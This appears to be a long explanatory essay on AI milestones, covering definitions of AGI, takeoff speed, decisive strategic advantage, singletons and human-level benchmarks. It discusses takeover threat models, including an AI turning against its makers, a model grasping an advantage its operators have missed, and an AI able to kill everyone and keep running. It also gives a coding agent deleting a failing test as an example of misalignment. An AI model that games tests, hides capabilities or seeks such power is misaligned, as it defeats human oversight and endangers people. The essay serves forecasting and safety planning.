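# Decisive strategic advantage and human-level capability as thresholds in AI development

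## What AI milestones are for, and the terms used to state them

An AI milestone is a stated level of machine ability, or of machines' effect on the world, that people use to make forecasts and time decisions. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can solve about as broad a range of problems as a person can. A forecast such as "AGI in five years" is hard to use without knowing which event the speaker means. It could be the day a laboratory first runs a program that does most office work as well as people do, or the day one laboratory's AI is so strong that no rival can field another. These events might happen in the same month or decades apart, and they call for different preparations.

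This confusion was evident after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within a week, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI when the idea was still disreputable, told George Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Huang and Goertzel may well agree about everything Astra can do and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

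### Three uses of a milestone

People use AI milestones to forecast dates, set deadlines for safety work and trigger policies. A milestone clear enough for a forecast can still be useless as a policy trigger.

Forecasts are very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so a difference in meaning seems unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, attributes the gap to framing. It also reports that the AGI forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus questions need conditions that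 someone can check, and those conditions set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI do, so 2033 and 2047 need not contradict each other. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different dates from the same data.

The deadline for safety work depends on which milestone the work must precede. Much of this work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A coding agent that makes a failing test pass by deleting the test is a small example of misalignment, because the programmer wanted working code. Suppose alignment research needs ten more years, and the event after which mistakes become irreversible is eight years away. The researchers are then already late, even if another event also called AGI is thirty years away. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed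 a similar concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If researchers choose too late a milestone, their work will be unfinished when it is needed, but too early a milestone pushes them towards work that produces quick results. For some dangers, no definition of AGI gives the right deadline. Sarma and colleagues note that a system well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

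Milestones are hardest to use as triggers, because someone has to decide at the time whether the condition holds. The same charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. The typical condition it gives is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This trigger depends on a forecast of AGI, so any ambiguity about what counts as AGI makes the trigger ambiguous too.

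OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows the difficulty of making money depend on the term "AGI". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the contract's AGI clause from 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine when that had happened. Documents that came to light in December 2024 showed that the companies had agreed on a financial test: AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they rewrote the deal so that payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The profit test could be checked,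 but it did not measure how general a system was, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product or build a very general system and give it away.

Sarma and colleagues suggest more direct triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revisit plans that assume slow progress. They also describe 2024 wargames in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

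### How far definitions of AGI differ

The term AGI began as a contrast with the AI systems of the early 2000s, which each did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. A general system could, for example, draft a contract and then debug a payroll system without anyone rebuilding it in between. Generality in this sense is separate from skill. Musser illustrates this with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges AGI by generality alone and holds that it arrived with language models.

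Most definitions also require a level of skill, but they set different standards for it. The earliest definition cited in *AGI*, an overview by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, comes from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It requires systems that rival the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it on ten equally weighted mental abilities with tests adapted from human psychology. The AI researcher François Chollet asks whether a system can efficiently pick up new skills outside its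 training data.

Developers could train a system on examples of nearly every desk job, so that it does most desk work very well but retains nothing from one day to the next. It would have a fair claim to be AGI under OpenAI's definition, at least if desk work makes up most of the work that the definition counts. It could not score above 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it would get no credit for storing long-term memories. It would probably fail Chollet's standard, because its skill came from the training data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that three of the most cited recent definitions measure three different quantities, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. If that is right, further evidence about what a system can do will not settle whether it is AGI.

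Even under a single definition, measurement doesn't settle whether an AI has reached AGI. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, which is close to what Chollet cares about. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even scores at or near the maximum would not prove AGI.

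For a long time the differences between definitions of AGI mattered little. In a 2026 essay the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that if AI had improved evenly across skills, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Its progress has instead been uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% in October 2025, with strong results on knowledge and very poor ones on long-term memory. Systems like this meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner recommends replacing the term AGI with the specific event that is supposed to change things, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. That seems clearly right for deadlines and triggers. The term is hard to avoid elsewhere because most of the forecasts and arguments use it, but it is informative only when the speaker says which definition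 they mean.

### Past the human level: superintelligence and takeoff

The idea that machines might surpass human ability and keep improving is older than the term AGI. In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century, which did not happen, but his argument does not depend on the date.

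Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early form of the alignment problem. Later retellings often drop it, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes it in full. Vinge doubted that such a machine would be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

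Two features of Good's argument matter for choosing a milestone. The definition requires superiority at everything, but the explosion depends only on skill at designing machines, so an AI that was excellent at AI research and poor at much else might set it off. The introductory site AISafety.info uses the usual name for such a system, "seed AI", and says it need not be an AGI at the start. The argument also does not establish how fast the explosion would be. Better machines would design better machines, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

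Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what people now call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains. An AI that was better than anyone alive at protein design, diplomacy and writing novels would be an example, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it excels in only one domain.

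Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* took up the question of speed. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. If an AI drew level with human researchers in March and outclassed the whole of science by June, that would be a takeoff of three months. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. His model of it is a ratio:

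$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimization power", the effort going into improving the system, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", how hard it is to turn effort into improvement. People supply most of the effort at first, but the AI supplies most of it after a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. Suppose that from then on $O$ grows in proportion to $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, the two cancel and growth is only linear. Much of the dispute about takeoff is therefore about $R$ and how soon the crossover comes. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that a slow one remained possible. The guide's author doubts the argument, especially its assumption that either a high ratio of $O$ to $R$ before the crossover would produce explosive growth or the crossover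 is close.

The choice of milestone also matters more when takeoff is slower. Planners can treat human-level AI and superintelligence as one event if takeoff lasts a weekend, but if it lasts thirty years, a plan tied to the wrong milestone could be off by decades.

### Deployment, and two candidate thresholds

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, not just building it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had deployed GPT-6 Astra to the public but kept in-house a model that it described as more capable, which it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is put into operation in widely used products or workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Under this scheme, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts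 no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

A narrow reading of deployment, however, omits uses that matter for safety and power. A laboratory that sells nothing can still use its best model for research or for breaking into computers, and a rival would have reason to care. Discussions of stopping others from deploying AGI should therefore include such private use.

After the chapter on takeoff, Bostrom's book turns from how clever an AI becomes to how much power the AI or its owner might gain over everyone else. The extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", one great enough for complete world domination. Cleverness and power each suggest a milestone. AI crosses a human-level threshold when it can match people at some task, job or field, such as the technical work of a capable engineer in a messy area of science. It crosses what can be called the prevention threshold when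 it, or the group running it, could stop everyone else from deploying AGI.

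## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. Such a project would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages" high enough for the project to gain "complete world domination". Later writers mostly keep this wording or a close variant, but they differ on how long the advantage must last and whether the holder must be willing to use it.

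### Who holds it, over whom and for how long

In Bostrom's definition, a machine intelligence project holds the advantage, and that project might belong to a company, a government or an alliance. The people who build a system do not necessarily hold the advantage. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, but the US government decided what to do with the bombs.

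The AI itself could also hold a DSA. Bostrom thought a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have one, but that the system might be able to assert itself against its makers as well as everyone else. Its developers would hold the advantage only if it did what they intended.

A very capable AI may also give nobody a DSA. In *Superintelligence 7*, the next instalment of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform all of humanity without forming a single strategic unit, because different parties might control different copies. If a company sold the same model to every bank, ministry and army, no customer would gain an advantage over the others. Grace regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies.

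A team seeking a decisive strategic advantage is competing with everyone else on Earth. In a guest contribution to the guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and even then it would produce only a modest fraction of total output. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A commenter objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone, because overpowering the main armies might be enough and it could steal much of what it needed.

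Output is probably a poor measure of the advantage a developer needs if it can strike first or turn its rivals against each other. Other commenters on Grace's post brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated states of millions. The Spaniards had help from local allies and from diseases to which they were immune. Bostrom's phrase "and other advantages" could include factors like these. For an AI developer, they might be money, surprise or a government's protection.

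Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration. An advantage that lasted a month would count if the holder could take control of the world within that month. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition: the ability to "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They also consider adversaries who expect an American DSA to be temporary, but a temporary DSA is close to a contradiction under their definition, though it makes sense under Bostrom's. Bostrom's version is more useful for choosing a milestone because it identifies the moment when someone could take control, even if they have not yet secured it.

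Bostrom also does not require the holder of a DSA to use it. He asks separately whether a project would get a DSA and whether it would use one, and Patell and Guest's proposal assumes that a state could have a DSA and not use it. Pimpale instead includes "plausible political will" in the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a blog series on how an actor might gain a DSA. On this view, a weapon that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count toward a DSA. For example, a terrorist group might accept a plague that killed 99% of humanity and spared a few immune people, but a democracy would not.

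This is partly right, since nobody yields to a threat they know to be empty. But intentions are much less stable than capabilities. Patell and Guest note that a state's aims can swing when its officials are replaced or change their minds. If the definition included will, an election could create or abolish a DSA overnight without any change in weapons or data centres. It seems cleaner to define the advantage by what the holder could do, and to treat its willingness to act as a separate question.

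### From advantage to singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already described the outcome a DSA might lead to. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. People living under a singleton could pursue conflicting aims, as they do in a liberal state. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, for example by ending an arms race that no country dares to leave first.

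An agency with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton by using that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. Bostrom thought this arrangement might be perpetually stable if surveillance became good enough to catch every internal challenger early. In the case of AI, the leading project would disable its competitors while it still could, making permanent a lead they might otherwise have closed.

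A singleton could also form even if no one ever had a DSA. For instance, all advanced societies might converge on the same values, or adopt a moral code that rewards people for favouring others who follow it.

A holder might also decline to create a singleton. Bostrom's book gives several reasons why human groups would hesitate. They tend to avoid large gambles, many have scruples, they can't be sure what would follow, and the likely losses would be hard to bear. Their members also have reason to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 might then turn on the remaining 25, and all of them can foresee this. An AI that acted as a single agent would not have this problem, and Bostrom thought the other restraints might be weaker for it too. If he is right, an AI with a DSA is more likely to create a singleton than a government with one.

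### A relation between a holder and its rivals

Developers can test whether their AI matches a human engineer without knowing anything about their competitors, but a DSA depends on how its holder compares with its rivals at a particular time. If thieves published a complete copy of the world's most powerful AI, the AI would score the same on every test, but the laboratory that had it would lose most of its advantage. If fires instead destroyed every rival's data centres, the laboratory might gain a DSA without improving its AI. Human-level milestones also involve a comparison, but with people, whose abilities don't change because a competitor has trained a new model.

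A technology can therefore be decisive at one time but not at another. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Whether a technology gives a group a decisive advantage may depend on how quickly it develops. In 2017 Rob Bensinger and a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, drafted an estimate of how hard it would be to develop nanotechnology about as capable as the machinery in living cells. They asked what level of it would give a group a decisive advantage if the group had it in 2017. They specified the year because they thought the same level would not necessarily be decisive if human engineers reached it gradually, over several decades, since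 leaks, regulation and competition would make it harder for one group to pull far ahead. They expected a group to pull ahead much more easily if the technology advanced too fast for those obstacles to matter, which they believed AGI might make possible.

So a forecaster who defines the threshold by an invention, such as the first AI that can design nanotechnology, would also have to specify what everyone else has by then, including their defences. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to superintelligence, similarly argues that military advantage is necessarily relative. If superintelligence improved a state's military only gradually, the paper argues, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. It adds that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather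 than by developing it first.

A decisive strategic advantage also depends on what rivals know. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which a holder can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. A nuclear arsenal is public, and its owner can often get its way by threatening to use it. A drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from its government is covert. Threatening anyone with the swarm would give the government a chance to seize it, so the company has to attack to gain anything from it.

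Two narrower terms specify the kind of advantage. Katzke and Futerman use "decisive military advantage" for an advantage over states that lack superintelligence, which would require undermining a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND modeling study, defines the term in its title as a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself through the economy. The gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and without a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Like Bostrom's, this definition requires a capacity for dominance but no intention to use it. But because it is defined by a trend, a country could have this advantage while the gap was still small and its rivals could still defend themselves.

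### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Discussions of DSAs often conflate the power to destroy, the power to dominate, the power to stop rival AGI, and safety from retaliation. An actor can have some of these without the others.

The power to destroy is probably the easiest to get. A group that released a lethal virus might kill hundreds of millions of people without gaining control of anything. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because the holder may also have to be invulnerable to any existing or future attack. Sotala (2018) uses "major strategic advantage" for the lower bar of posing a catastrophic risk to human society, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Domination might not require any destruction, though. Bostrom imagines a frontrunner so good at propaganda that it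 persuades most people in other countries to lay down their arms.

In nuclear strategy, a secure second strike is a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, as Nikita Lalwani defined it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A state whose rivals had lost this ability would be safe from nuclear retaliation, but it might still be unable to occupy or govern them.

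According to Patell and Guest, a DSA requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below "unacceptably disastrous levels". This standard is lower than perfect safety, and it depends partly on the holder's attitudes. A dictator willing to lose several cities could have a DSA with weapons that would not give one to a more cautious government. Even a definition based on capability therefore can't completely exclude the holder's tolerance for losses, which is part of what Pimpale wanted to include.

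### Whether prevention takes less power than domination

The power to prevent rival AGI looks weaker than domination because it blocks only one activity. Its holder could still have no say over other countries' taxes, borders or schools. Bostrom allowed for a singleton that interfered almost as little. It could be a superintelligence that only enforced certain background conditions, and people would hardly notice it in daily life.

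However, prevention has to work everywhere and keep working, because one overlooked laboratory or a lapse ten years later could undo it. Governments often fail to meet this standard within their own borders. They have never eliminated illegal drugs, for example, partly because some can be made in a small room with cheap equipment.

The difficulty of preventing AGI therefore depends on what it takes to build it. If it takes a data centre costing billions of dollars, an enforcer has relatively few sites to watch. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research requires only a personal computer. If the same turned out to be true of building AGI, an enforcer would have to watch nearly everyone, and a government that ruled the world in every ordinary sense could still fail to prevent AGI.

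A dominant power might not need to go that far. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that the first AGI could let others exist, monitor them and interfere only with those that became too powerful. An AGI that could do only this would not meet the prevention threshold, since others would still be deploying AGI. But it might achieve most of what people want from prevention, as long as it could reliably identify which systems were becoming dangerous.

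The power needed also depends on who resists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes two ways people who expect the first superintelligence to bring a DSA imagine using it against other AI programmes. Its owners could shut them down by force or the threat of force, or a coalition of democracies could stay ahead and use its position to press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement.

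Pimpale counts an enforceable treaty as a possible route to a DSA. If the leading countries set up a joint project, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, and punished defectors severely, the project's collective leadership would hold the advantage. States that consented would in effect move from the rivals' side to the holder's. If every major power agreed, the remaining work would be closer to policing, such as finding smuggled chips and small secret projects, and might not require superhuman AI. If one nuclear-armed state refused, the others would have to override it on a matter it might consider vital to its survival, which is not far short of dominating it.

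Prevention can also turn into domination over time. An attacker could sabotage a rival's project without conquering anything, but the rival would rebuild, so the attacker would have to find and sabotage the new project too. Pimpale argues that an actor who can permanently halt its rivals' technological development while continuing its own will eventually dominate the world. That seems right if the actor does continue, but it would not apply to a treaty organisation that stopped everyone, including its own members, from building AGI. Prevention is clearly weaker than domination when the major powers consent or the enforcer accepts the same limits, but it differs little from domination when one state imposes it on unwilling great powers and keeps developing its own AI.

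### The nuclear monopoly and other hard cases

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union developed its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom writes that the US may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to achieve one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

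The US tried to get consent instead. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. No great power could have used its veto to escape punishment for a breach. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet bloc at the United Nations, and he rejected the plan.

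It is doubtful whether force would have worked. One commenter on Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have provoked it into overrunning the rest of Europe, and American bombers might not have got through its air defences. Another commenter thought the US would have found it very hard to stay dominant. Grace found American domination plausible, but added that a small group within the country could hardly have achieved it for itself.

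Nobody can test these claims, but the doubts seem reasonable for the first years, when the US had few bombs. It could destroy cities, and no other country could respond with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet army could have retaliated in other ways. The US never used force to stop a rival from building a bomb, so it is unknown whether it could have succeeded. A nuclear war would also have killed an appalling number of people. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's later remark that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" after such a war. So even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon was not clearly a DSA, although it might have become one with a few more years and a much larger arsenal.

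Suppose a terrorist group could kill everyone on Earth, including its own members. It would not have a DSA, because nobody would be left to dominate or be dominated. But it could stop everyone else from deploying AGI, so on a literal reading it would have crossed the prevention threshold. A milestone about controlling AGI shouldn't include such a group. The simplest fix is to require that the holder could survive the attempt. An AI that could kill everyone and keep running would still count, as it should, since this is one of the outcomes planners most need to foresee.

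A group that could halt all its rivals for only six months is harder to classify. If it needed four months to develop a way of renewing the halt indefinitely, it would arguably already have a DSA on Bostrom's definition, provided that it could go on to dominate the world. If it needed three years, it could only delay its rivals. A temporary halt is decisive if the group can make it permanent before it ends. That depends on how quickly the group's AI is improving, so a six-month halt could be far more useful in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

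A company could have a DSA without knowing it. For example, its newest model might be able to disable every rival's data centres and defences, but nobody at the company has tested this. The company would still have a DSA under Bostrom's definition, which requires only that its advantages be sufficient. But it would have no reason to act until it found out, and by then its rivals might have caught up. If the model recognised what it could do and its operators did not, only the model would be in a position to use the advantage. False beliefs also matter. Patell and Guest warn that if other countries see American AI as a severe enough threat, the risk that they take extreme preventive action may rise, even if a DSA is technically impossible.

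## Human-level milestones and the engineer in a messy scientific domain

Suppose a battery company finds that cells from one of its production lines lose capacity after a year and asks an engineer to fix the problem. The factory has lost two weeks of humidity records. The engineer's manager wants a "better" battery but hasn't decided how much extra cost or fire risk to accept for a longer life. To test a possible fix, the engineer has to charge and discharge cells for months, and nobody has a list of correct answers to compare the results with. An AI that matched the engineer would have to cope with everything that makes this domain messy: incomplete data, physical experiments, unclear goals, slow feedback and no answer key.

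Mathematics is much cleaner because once someone has written a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step and reject a wrong proof, however convincing it sounds. The program doesn't check whether the theorem was worth proving, so some of mathematics is still messy. Some work in messy fields is also clean, such as calculating how much charge a battery cell should hold.

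The difference affects how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and receives a reward for the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. A developer could grade a million proofs automatically, but a million battery tests would need a million batteries and several months.

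*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, scores the messiness of tasks by giving each one a point for every factor present from a list of 16, such as being novel or involving a limited resource. *The length of horizons*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the results. METR's test tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In one set of tasks, each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. An engineer who overheats the only prototype can't start again, but very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, as the paper warns in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

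Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation the researchers studied. A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, tested several simple explanations of where AI does best and found little or no support for any of them, although its author mostly attributed this to limits in the data and method. The distinction between clean and messy work is therefore only a rough guide to what AI can do.

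### Bensinger's STEM-level AGI

Rob Bensinger's "STEM-level AGI" is the best-known milestone that clearly includes messy science. He defined it in 2023 in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. GPT-4 arguably already counted as AGI under some definitions, and he wanted a term for the level at which he thought AI could cause human extinction. His first definition was an AGI with "the basic mental machinery" for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. Such a system might still know no physics, like a clever person who has never studied it.

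Bensinger conceded that "basic mental machinery" is vague. John von Neumann could not do science as a small child, but his brain would develop into one that could, and someone might argue that GPT-4 was in a similar position. Bensinger disagreed, but he offered an alternative definition based on performance, which is AI that can match smart humans across all the scientific work that people do in one hard science. He expected any AI at that level to be able to generalise to the other sciences. The definition does not depend on that prediction, so an AI that could do everything chemists do but nothing that geologists do would still meet it.

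Readers asked Bensinger which humans he had in mind. He answered that the AI should be at least as productive as a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a field that requires understanding the physical world well. It would not have to match a Nobel laureate. He wasn't sure of the right percentile, but suggested the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates.

He also said that running experiments and using physical tools should count. This makes the milestone much harder to reach than one based on reasoning alone, since an AI with excellent ideas about batteries would also have to build and test the batteries. It is unclear whether the AI could pass by instructing human technicians. Senior scientists often work this way, so ruling it out would be odd, but allowing it would credit the AI with the technicians' skills, such as noticing a loose wire.

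Bensinger thought GPT-4 fell short because it had very little ability to do new scientific work. He believed it lacked some of the mental operations that top scientists use, rather than just performing them more slowly, though he admitted this was an overall impression from comparing their output. He also suggested, as a thought experiment, that a million chimpanzees with billions of years would probably never build a superintelligence, but top human scientists eventually would. He was mostly happy to call an AI STEM-level if it eventually would too. This conveys the kind of ability he meant, but no laboratory could use it as a test.

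Bensinger also dates the milestone in an unusual way, counting STEM-level AGI as invented when a developer first correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year. The date could therefore pass before there was any system to test, and outsiders might learn of it only later.

### Ngo's time-limited comparison

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree. He calls a system a $t$-AGI if it can outperform most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task and the AI has no time limit. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI would have to do exam papers and most tasks in office jobs. A one-month AGI would have to make new scientific discoveries and carry out plans such as founding a startup. A one-year AGI would have to do "basically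 everything", because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

One commenter raised a difficulty that applies directly to messy engineering. After spending a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, he could respond to a proposed design change within a second. No outsider could have done so without that exploration. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is with the whole project, and that an AI would need to be a one-month AGI to do it.

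This reply is reasonable, but it leaves another problem. The same commenter expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book long before it could do a month of original lidar research, although both might take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but thought it would master them closer together in time than people would expect without his framework. If the gaps are large, $t$ is a poor guide to AI's ability in any particular field. A system that could do a year's work in mathematics but only an hour's work in a laboratory would get a low score, because the definition requires success on most cognitive tasks, and that score would not reflect its ability in mathematics.

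### Survey definitions and psychological tests

Forecasting surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" but define it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, counted a machine as reaching that level if it could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey behind the 2047 and 2116 forecasts. That survey used a much higher standard, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except where being human is itself an advantage, as in jury service. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the term means being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the forecasters' median date was 2030. A machine that could do all desk work superbly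 but couldn't repair a sink might meet this last definition, but not the one in the 2023 survey.

Grace and colleagues don't know why their respondents put the automation of all occupations so much later than the automation of all tasks. Unlike those asked about tasks, the people asked about occupations had first considered four specific ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind messy parts that the phrase "every task" does not. If this speculation is right, forecasts of human-level AI depend partly on whether people imagine clean or messy work.

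Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, not against jobs. They distinguish human-level AI, their subject, from "economy-level AI", and leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. Most well-educated adults can't fix a battery production line, so an AI could score 100% and still be much worse than the engineer at the engineer's job. An AI with a much lower score might also be very useful in some sciences. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but zero for storing new long-term memories. That last ability might matter most in the engineer's job, which involves learning over many months how one particular factory behaves.

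*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that this definition does not specify whether an AI only has to perform well when someone prompts it. An exam provides the questions, but the battery engineer may have to realise, without anyone asking, that the missing humidity records matter.

### Which humans, how many copies and at what cost

These definitions leave four questions open, and the answers can move a milestone by years.

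The first is which humans the AI has to match. Ngo points out that most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so comparing the AI with the average person makes little sense for skilled work. Even among experts, it matters how well they know the job. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the AI completes with a given reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the human times were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who had run the battery line for ten years might do the equivalent in twenty minutes, and an AI that matched the new hire would still be far behind that person.

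It is just as unclear how broad human-level capability must be. Bensinger's performance-based version requires only one hard science, while the 2023 survey definition covers every task. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are a poor model of generality, since even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They also object that any standard based on performing tasks requires an ever-growing list of tests, and prefer to measure how quickly a system learns something new. Learning speed is relevant to messy work, where every problem is partly new, but someone setting a safety deadline also needs to know what the system can already do.

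It is also unclear whether one copy of the AI has to match one person. Ngo sets this question aside because he expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. He extends his definition to groups with the term $(t,n)$-AGI, meaning an AI that beats any $n$ humans working together for time $t$. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. An AI that matches one engineer falls far short of that, but a company that could run 100,000 copies of it might have something closer to a very large engineering firm.

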